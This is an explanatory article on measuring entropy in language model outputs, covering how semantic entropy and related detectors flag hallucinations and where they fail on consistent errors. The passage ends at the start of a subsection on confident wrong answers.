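# What the entropy of model outputs reveals about safety and what it hides

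## What is the entropy of a model's output, and how is it measured?

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his mathematical theory of communication, and it applies to large language models because they compute a probability distribution every time they produce a word. Entropy is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one continuation and high when many continuations are about equally likely. Researchers use it to flag answers that a model may have made up, to watch for a loss of variety during training, and to decide when a system should decline to answer. Most of the confusion about entropy comes from computing it for quite different things and using the same name for all of them.

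### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (often 100,000 or more), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text. The model computes a new probability distribution for the next position, and the process repeats until it produces a token that marks the end.

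*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as one function applied to the result of another. The first function maps the prompt and the model's parameters to next-token distributions, and the second, decoding, maps those distributions to the final text. In principle the first step involves no chance, since the same preceding text gives the same probabilities. Randomness enters at decoding, which is why the same question can get two different answers.

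The simplest way to decode is to sample each token in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature adjusts the proportions first:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model's distribution is unchanged. Lower temperatures sharpen it and higher ones flatten it. Near zero, the most likely token is selected every time. Other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, gives the example of three tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a "top-P" of 0.5. The first two probabilities add up to 0.5, so only those two tokens can be selected.

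### The formula

For a distribution with probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

The term −log p measures how surprising an outcome with probability p is. It is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprise across all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

If one token at a position has probability 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, the first contributes 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.095 nats, to the entropy, and the other two contribute 0.05 × 3.0, or about 0.15 nats, each. The total is about 0.39 nats. Four equally likely tokens give log 4, or about 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. Entropy is sometimes easier to interpret as a number of equally likely options, found by raising e to the entropy. That number is about 1.5 for the first distribution and 4 for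 the second.

Temperature changes these figures. At T = 2, the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 become roughly 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and the entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.85 nats. At T = 0.5, it drops to 0.04 nats. The model and the question are the same in each case, so an entropy figure means little without the temperature.

Entropy also differs from confidence, though people often use the two words interchangeably. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat uncertainty, of which entropy is one measure, as a property of the whole distribution for a given question, and confidence as a property of one particular output. In the example above, the entropy is low, but if the model samples one of the 0.05 tokens, the confidence in that token is low too. Entropy can also vary while confidence stays the same. If a model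 gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.5, the confidence in that answer is the same whether the other half goes to a single alternative or is shared evenly among a thousand, but the entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and about 4.15 in the second.

### Tokens, responses and meanings

The formula above gives the entropy at one position in the text, called token entropy. *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the usual way, as the entropy of the distribution over the whole vocabulary at step t, given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Researchers commonly average token entropy over a response's tokens to get one figure for the response.

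A second quantity is the entropy over whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and this product shrinks fast: a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.95 each make a response with a probability of about 0.6%. No one can add up the formula over every possible response, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different sequences of just twenty. Researchers sample some responses instead and average −log p over them. On average this equals the sum of the token entropies along the way, so long responses tend to have high entropy merely because they are long, and many methods divide by length to compensate. (The names are no help here. The measure that Zhu and colleagues call "sequence entropy" is the mean token entropy.)

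The third quantity is how much the answers vary in meaning. The best-known version, semantic entropy, is calculated by grouping sampled answers with the same meaning and then applying the entropy formula to the groups.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A model asked for the capital of France gives one of four replies with equal probability: "The capital is Paris", "Its capital is Paris", "That would be Paris", or "I'd say it's Paris". If each word is one token, all the uncertainty falls on the first word. When asked for the birth year of an obscure painter, the same model writes the same twenty-token sentence each time except for the year, which is a single token and is equally likely to be any of four years.

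| Entropy, in nats | Capital of France | Painter's birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Whole responses | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Meanings | 0 | 1.39 |

Mean token entropy is five times as high in the harmless case as in the painter case, where at least three of the model's four years must be wrong. The entropy of whole responses does not distinguish the two cases. Only the variety of meanings identifies the painter case as the one where the model is guessing.

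When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning may already determine the answer. Token entropy at the answer can then be tiny even though a second run would reason to a different answer. Ou and colleagues note that runs can also reach the same result through different reasoning.

Real data support the worry about averages. Zhu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and found that their distributions of mean token entropy largely overlapped. But incorrect solutions had between 1.7 and 3.6 times as many entropy spikes, which were either steady climbs over a run of tokens or sharp rebounds after a low-entropy stretch. The researchers combined counts of both patterns with the variance of the entropy into an instability score. They then had a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, produce sixteen solutions per problem and chose the answer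 by a vote that gave more weight to solutions with lower instability scores. Accuracy over four benchmarks was 60.6%, compared with 50.9% when the weights came from mean token entropy. The score does not adjust spike counts for length, so long solutions have more chances to look unstable, which may account for some of the advantage. Still, the result suggests that averaging discards much of the useful information in token entropy.

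### Where the distribution comes from

Training produces the distribution that all these measures describe, usually in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. On average, this penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so pretraining favours a spread-out distribution wherever human writing varies. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way on a much smaller set of example responses that developers want the model to imitate.

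The next stage is preference training, which uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically train a second model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a second model to predict the judgements. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards responses that an automatic check finds correct, as in mathematics and code. These later stages favor good responses, but the reward itself does not encourage keeping several good responses about equally likely.

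In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model viewed as a rule for choosing what to do next. Policy entropy is token entropy averaged over many prompts and sampled responses, and engineers plot it during training. A steep fall towards zero is called entropy collapse. Policy entropy describes the state of a model in training, so it doesn't indicate whether any single answer is right.

### Calibration and AUROC

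To test a measure of uncertainty, researchers need questions with known answers and a standard for judging the measure. Two standards are common, and a measure can do well on one but fail the other.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Liu and colleagues define it as perfect when the expected share of correct answers among those with confidence c is c. For example, 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Entropy in nats is not a probability of being correct, so calibration in this sense applies only after it is converted into one.

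AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the risk score is entropy, and two wrong answers score 1.2 and 0.3 while two right ones score 0.1 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

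A model that attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence ruins a model's calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show what threshold to use for flagging answers. Ou and colleagues found that larger models gave lower uncertainty estimates on every method they could compare, so a threshold in nats that suits one model may be wrong for a larger one.

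Both standards also depend on how researchers grade the answers. For free-form text, they may use human graders, another language model, or a count of overlapping words, and Liu and colleagues warn that this choice can strongly affect an experiment's conclusions.

### Who can measure it

Token entropy requires the model's output probabilities. Methods that compare sampled answers require only the model's responses, but they need several responses to the same question instead of one. Surveys call access to the probabilities white-box and access to the responses alone black-box. The black-box methods do not seem to perform much worse. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on five models, using trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. Two methods that measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another performed best overall, and neither uses probabilities from the tested model.

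This is fortunate, because by late 2026 the main laboratories had removed most white-box access to their strongest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 lists custom temperature and log probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra does not support. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, gives a more general rule that requests must leave out both settings unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

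Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes how each setting behaves when developers call Claude models through OpenAI's software library. Requests for log probabilities are ignored, and the field for them is always empty. On Claude 4.7 and later models, any temperature below 1 produces an error, and the interface caps higher values at 1. Each request returns exactly one answer. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 7 October 2026 add that temperature and the related sampling settings can each trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

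Google also deprecated the sampling settings for its Gemini models on 21 July 2026, and Google Cloud tells developers who move to Gemini 4 to remove them. J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned probabilities but the newer models did not. The reply was that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this is intended. Since 18 September, Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them.

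For these leading models, then, the laboratories can measure token entropy and outsiders mostly cannot. Outside researchers can compute it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as Zhu and colleagues did in their experiments. Outsiders can still sample any model repeatedly, but the results are harder to interpret when the decoding rule is unknown. A temperature fixed at 1 causes no problem, because sampling then follows the model's own distribution. But Google Cloud describes its 3.x models as managing their own sampling. If outsiders don't know the rule and get ten identical answers, they cannot be sure whether the model's distribution was narrow or the decoding narrowed it.

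Even with full access, entropy by itself can't show whether an answer is correct or what happens to someone who acts on it, because the formula uses only the model's probabilities. Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia. One puts 0.9 on Canberra and 0.05 each on Sydney and Melbourne. The other puts 0.9 on Sydney and 0.05 each on Canberra and Melbourne. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.39 nats, although only the first model favors the correct answer. Other evidence is needed to establish when entropy is related to truth or harm.

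## How does semantic entropy detect made-up answers, and how well does it work?

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Semantic entropy is the best-known attempt to detect hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to detect one kind, which the paper calls confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so something irrelevant, such as the random seed used in sampling, can change them. For instance, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one run and incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D" on the next.

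The researchers exclude several other kinds of error from the method's scope. A model may repeat a misconception that was common in its training data, produce falsehoods because training rewarded them, or make the same reasoning mistake every time. Sampling again doesn't reveal these errors, because the model repeats the same wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues think it is unhelpful to group all these errors together as hallucination, because their causes differ even when they look alike.

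### From ten answers to one number

The researchers sample ten answers to a question at a temperature of 1, excluding the least likely tokens, and compute the entropy from these answers. They also generate an eleventh answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt and mark right or wrong.

The method then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same semantic cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "She was born in Lyon in 1820" entails "She was born in Lyon", but the reverse doesn't hold because the shorter sentence leaves out the year, so the two belong to different clusters. A second language model judges entailment in the context of the question, so "Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" counts as equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris". Farquhar and colleagues chose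 GPT-3.5 to judge sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. An answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster. For ten answers, this takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison can require two entailment judgments.

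The last step is to give each cluster a probability and apply the entropy formula:

P(C_i) = Σ_{s in C_i} p(s) / Σ_j Σ_{s in C_j} p(s)

SE = −Σ_i P(C_i) log P(C_i)

C_i is a cluster and p(s) is the probability of a sampled answer s. The researchers average each answer's token log-probabilities instead of adding them, so that long answers are comparable with short ones. These scores can sum to more than one, so the first formula divides by their total.

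Suppose four sampled answers have length-adjusted probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first three mean the same thing. The two clusters then score 2.1 and 0.3. Dividing each score by their total, 2.4, gives probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125, and the semantic entropy is 0.38 nats. Farquhar and colleagues write that the length adjustment has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

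For models that hide their probabilities there is a discrete version, which simply uses the share of the samples in each cluster. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

For ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0 if they all agree to log 10, or 2.30 nats, if they all differ. In the four-answer example above, the discrete version would give 0.56 nats instead of 0.38, because it ignores that the odd answer out was also the least probable. As the number of samples grows, the discrete version approaches the entropy of the distribution of meanings that the model would produce.

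Ten samples can miss less likely answers. An alternative answer with a probability of 5% fails to appear in ten samples about 60% of the time, so the model might still give a different answer even when the semantic entropy of the ten samples is zero. Semantic entropy also gives one score per question, so all ten answers in the 7-2-1 case have the same score of 0.80 nats, although the single outlier may well deserve more suspicion.

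The grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail, because whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on why someone is asking. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers said 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Strict two-way entailment separates these, since the year doesn't imply the day, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

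### What the 2024 experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. This gave 30 combinations of model and question set, with 400 test questions per set. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Some of the questions come with reference passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. GPT-4 marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

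Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about four times in five. Naive entropy, which the researchers computed from the same samples without grouping them by meaning, reached 0.691. Nearly all of the difference must come from the grouping, since little else changed.

Two other methods did about as well as naive entropy. P(True), which scored 0.698, shows the model its own sampled answers and up to twenty worked examples, then asks whether its best answer is true. The risk score comes from the probability the model gives to "True". Embedding regression, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer would be right, scored 0.687. It did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because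 it needs no training examples. Its scores were also steady, between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well as the full one.

These figures cover all wrong answers, including consistent mistakes that the method was never meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a major share of all errors, because a classifier that could in principle learn to spot every kind of error still did worse. That inference is weaker than the result itself, because the classifier was a plain logistic regression trained on a few hundred examples and may have done worse for that reason.

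### Checking a biography claim by claim

This procedure doesn't work directly on whole paragraphs, because two paragraphs on the same subject hardly ever entail each other. Resampling each sentence doesn't help much either, because one version of the next sentence may be about a person's family and another about their career, and both may be true.

Farquhar and colleagues worked around this by turning each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. They checked the claims by hand and found that 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions to which the claim might be the answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, in as few words as possible, without seeing the claim. The researchers computed discrete semantic entropy over the three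 new answers plus the original claim, and averaged the result over the six questions.

Because GPT-4 often declined to answer, the researchers set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the replies contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". They also relaxed the matching rule, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted it.

Semantic entropy ranked true and false claims better than two alternatives, a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. Disagreement between the model's answers was a clearer sign that a claim was doubtful than the model's own verdict. But once the researchers discarded the riskiest fifth of the claims, the P(True) version was slightly more accurate on the rest.

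This test is small, with 45 false claims about 21 people. It also takes a lot of computation, because 18 new answers per claim add up to 2,700 answers for 21 short biographies, not counting the entailment judgments. Farquhar and colleagues say the weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim.

### Cheaper substitutes

In most later work, researchers try to get the same information from a single answer. One approach uses hidden states, the internal activations a model computes for each token before it produces next-token probabilities. In 2024 Jannik Kossen, who also worked on the original method, and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which are small classifiers that predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of one answer. To train a probe, developers sample answers to a set of questions, group them and compute the entropy.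 This takes a lot of computation, but they only do it once. They then fit the probe to predict which questions have high entropy. They don't need an answer key, because the probe's target is entropy, not correctness. After that, a new question requires only one answer and a trivial calculation.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same model outputs, included these probes. Averaged over the benchmark's tasks, their AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.78, depending on the model, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for semantic entropy itself. A probe can beat the measure it imitates if the imitation smooths out sampling noise. But the paper is inconsistent about what the probes were trained to predict. One table lists semantic entropy as the target, while the implementation notes describe fitting the probe to labels of "correct" and "hallucination". If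 the notes are right, the benchmark tested an ordinary correctness classifier under the probe's name, and the good scores don't show that hidden states predict semantic entropy.

The Calibrated Entropy Score does without hidden states as well. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compute it from the token entropies of one answer. They first collect token entropies from a batch of earlier answers and define F(x) as the share of those tokens with an entropy of x or less. The score for a new answer is

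CES = √(F(mean) × F(max))

where "mean" and "max" are the average and the highest token entropy in that answer. If the answer's average is higher than 80% of the reference tokens and its peak is higher than 98% of them, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or 0.89. F puts both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the model's usual level of entropy.

The peak is included because an average can hide one uncertain word, such as the obscure painter's birth year in the earlier example, where the token entropy peaked at 1.39 nats. In all 80 of their tests, Villani and colleagues found that token entropies in right and wrong answers differed in the shape of their distribution as well as their average. However, the differences were small. The widest gap between the two cumulative distributions was typically 0.10, and with thousands of tokens even slight differences become statistically significant.

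The 80 tests combined ten models, including four from OpenAI, with eight sets of questions. The Calibrated Entropy Score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the tests and used a fraction of the compute, though the difference in their average ranks was not statistically significant. Performance changed little whether the reference batch contained only correct answers or all answers, so users can build the batch without labels.

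The gain over an older and simpler measure is slim. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over an answer's tokens, which makes it a measure of how improbable the model's own wording was. Averaging the published AUROCs over the eight question sets gives the following:

| | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score | 0.678 | 0.665 |
| Perplexity | 0.674 | 0.660 |
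| Semantic entropy | 0.578 | 0.637 |

Perplexity already provided most of what the Calibrated Entropy Score offers. Villani and colleagues prove that the score's error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that the token entropies in an answer are independent, which they acknowledge is not strictly true. They computed the AUROCs on the same 500 answers that supplied the reference batch, a minor concern for the version without labels because no information about correctness could leak into it. The score loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens, and it requires output probabilities.

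### How scoring by word overlap flattered detectors

Many studies of hallucination detectors have used ROUGE to decide which answers count as wrong. ROUGE was designed to judge summaries by the words they share with a reference text. The usual version finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and studies typically count an answer as wrong if it scores below a threshold such as 0.3.

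Scoring answers by word overlap can produce errors in both directions. Suppose the reference answer to a question about fado is "Portugal" and the model replies "Fado is the national music of Portugal". Only one of the reply's seven words matches, so the score is 0.25 and a correct answer is counted as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model replies "1 October 1997", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the wrong date is marked correct.

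*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how scoring answers with ROUGE affects the measured performance of detectors. Three people marked 200 answers. They agreed with ROUGE on only 40% of the answers it classed as wrong, and with a language model acting as judge on 74% of the answers it classed as wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE does better than this in ordinary use. But ROUGE also penalizes long answers, and responses of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below its threshold whether they were true or not. Any detector whose score rises with length will therefore seem good at finding hallucinations. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in a model's answers, which adds no information, and the measured AUROC on a set of Google search questions rose from 0.852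 to 0.964.

They then scored the same detectors both ways on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, averaging over three sets of questions. EigenScore and effective rank, in the table below, measure how widely hidden states are spread.

| AUROC | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, model as judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
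| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Semantic entropy trails EigenScore on both models when answers are scored with ROUGE, but leads on both when a language model is the judge. The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on the search questions, from 0.852 to 0.584, which is close to guessing. Semantic entropy held up best of the six detectors in the study. The headline figure of 0.790 from 2024 was not affected by this problem, because Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the sentence-length answers and checked its marks against human judgment.

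The second finding in *The Illusion of Progress* is that answer length detected wrong answers almost as well as semantic entropy did. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones and to vary more in length, so Janiak and colleagues tested length as a detector, with the language model as judge and five example answers in the prompt to show the expected format. On Llama, the standard deviation of the length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. On Mistral, the average length reached 0.713, compared with 0.732. Semantic entropy was better by only about 0.02, although it needs a second language model to judge entailment.

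Semantic entropy and answer length may both respond to the same underlying uncertainty, because answers with different meanings usually differ in length too. The result therefore doesn't prove that semantic entropy is just an indirect measure of length. Length is also unreliable. Its standard deviation worked well on Llama but scored only 0.610 on Mistral, and it would be of little use when a prompt asks for a single word. Still, the result changes what counts as evidence for a detector. Semantic entropy's 0.10 lead over naive entropy in 2024 is less impressive if counting words does nearly as well, and the 2024 experiments did not compare it with length.

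### Where semantic entropy ranks in 2026

In OpenHalDet, a broader comparison, Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors, one of them in two versions, on 17 datasets that go beyond trivia to include summaries, mathematics, code, tool use and questions in many languages. They used four open-weight models, ran some further tests on a 70-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers. Semantic entropy ranked between 13th and 16th of the 17 detector versions, depending on the model.

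| Average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIND | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The comparison between semantic entropy and MIND, a small neural network that works on hidden states, is not quite fair. Li and colleagues trained MIND on labelled answers from the same datasets they tested it on, and the 2024 experiments showed that a trained detector can deteriorate on unfamiliar questions. Perplexity needs no training and no extra answers, yet it did better than semantic entropy on all four models. So did self-evaluation, a simpler method related to P(True) that prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues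 had noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might catch up with semantic entropy in more capable models. On the 70-billion-parameter model, self-evaluation beat semantic entropy on all seven datasets that Li and colleagues tried.

The type of task partly explains why semantic entropy's score dropped from 0.79 in 2024 to about 0.60. On trivia questions, the setting closest to the original experiments, it still had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79 on the four main models. On mathematics, it had 0.51 and 0.52 with the two Llama models, which is no better than guessing. The 2024 tests also included arithmetic but asked for a one-sentence answer, whereas Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning. An entailment model that compares the full texts may well put two solutions in different clusters just because their steps differ.

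The implementation probably also accounts for some of the drop. Li and colleagues took five samples instead of ten and judged entailment with RoBERTa, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5. They also weighted the samples by their likelihoods, and their description of this step mentions no adjustment for length. If they made none, two long responses with log-probabilities of −20 and −30 would get weights in a ratio of about 22,000 to 1. One sample would then take nearly all the weight, and the entropy would be near zero even if the answers disagreed. The discrete version, which counts samples instead of weighting them, would avoid this.

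Li and colleagues applied a rule for choosing the direction of each detector's score, and none of the AUROCs in the benchmark's tables falls below 0.50. This suggests that they reversed the score wherever a detector ranked answers the wrong way round. A real user wouldn't know when to do that, so the lowest results may look better than they should. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a smaller study with 600 answers from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, openly reported that semantic entropy gave correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones.

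Other studies also find that semantic entropy is no longer the best detector, but they differ on how far behind it is. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A classifier trained on internal activations outperformed both semantic entropy and another method based on repeated sampling. This version of semantic entropy grouped answers by the similarity of numerical representations of the text, not by entailment. The models' accuracy dropped sharply in the languages with less training data, but the detectors' performance often dropped far less, so a detector can remain useful where the model has become unreliable.

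Villani and colleagues' results suggest that the grouping step is a weak spot. They also tested kernel language entropy, which samples several answers and compares their meanings, as semantic entropy does, but measures how similar the answers are instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Averaged over the eight question sets, it had an AUROC of 0.675 on Llama 3 8B and 0.640 on GPT-4o mini, better than semantic entropy on both. A graded comparison can treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as close without calling them identical. Ou and colleagues also got strong results with similarity-based methods.

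None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, and people outside the laboratories can't run most of the higher-ranked detectors on those models, because MIND needs hidden states and perplexity needs token probabilities. Someone who can only send questions and collect replies can still use self-evaluation or compare samples, but even then discrete semantic entropy is not the obvious choice. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT checks whether the other samples contradict any sentence in the answer the user would receive, so it scores that answer rather than the question as a whole. On the trivia questions in OpenHalDet, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.92 on the four main models, while semantic entropy reached at most 0.79 with the same five samples.

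## What can go wrong while entropy stays low?

Low entropy means that a model's answers agree with one another, but they can all be wrong. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers, so a model that always names Canberra as the capital of Australia and one that always names Sydney both have a semantic entropy of zero. Taking more samples or grouping them better wouldn't change either value.

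Entropy can therefore detect errors only to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones. In *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's press release on the 2024 semantic entropy work, Sebastian Farquhar warned that AI fails most dangerously when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic".

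Models that have learned to decline questions they can't answer do so with low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that token probabilities then look the same for an honest "I don't know" as for a confident correct answer. Higher entropy usually goes with more errors, but on requests for citations this relationship reversed.

### How often models repeat the same mistake

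*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions where all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. With Qwen3-8B, 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong on a set of Chinese factual questions and 25% on English trivia. With Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 23% and 14%.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the share of wrong answers that were unanimous, meaning that all the samples fell into one semantic cluster. It tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. The share ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

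These shares limit how well semantic entropy can separate wrong answers from right ones. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. If a share c of the wrong answers has zero entropy, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − c/2, which is about 0.80 for the ambiguous questions and 0.50 for the summaries. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored 0.62 on the questions and 0.49 on the summaries.

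The 99% figure probably overstates how consistent the models were. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, which can be almost identical for two summaries that differ in a single name or figure. When they replaced the clusters with graded similarities, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75, so the samples must have differed in some informative way that the clusters didn't capture. But the graded version scored only 0.47 with GPT-4.1 mini.

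Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter grouping rule. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen sampled answers and the model's single most likely answer were all wrong and all entailed one another. They then measured how well several detectors distinguished correct answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

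| | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three on errors that vary and the worst on errors that repeat. Most of its scores on the repeated errors are below 0.5 because the researchers selected errors where the answers agreed with each other, while right answers sometimes vary a little.

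The same study compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes errors look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.9 and a single alternative with probability 0.1. Fifteen samples then all give the wrong answer about 21% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and all fifteen samples give it 83% of the time. Some of the study's self-consistent errors would therefore show up as disagreement at a higher temperature.

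Asking a different model can reveal repeated errors that resampling misses. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A second model is probably less useful when the mistake comes from human writing, since both models may have learned it. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of just 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around such common misconceptions. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 nats against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much for the difference to be useful.

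Training a model to decline doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a delusion as a wrong answer that the model gives with measured confidence above a threshold. After models were trained to reject incorrect answers, delusions persisted at a higher rate than other hallucinations.

### Certain and wrong, despite knowing the answer

The simplest explanation for a repeated mistake is that the model never learned the right answer. Two studies looked for a less obvious case, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it gives the right one to a different prompt.

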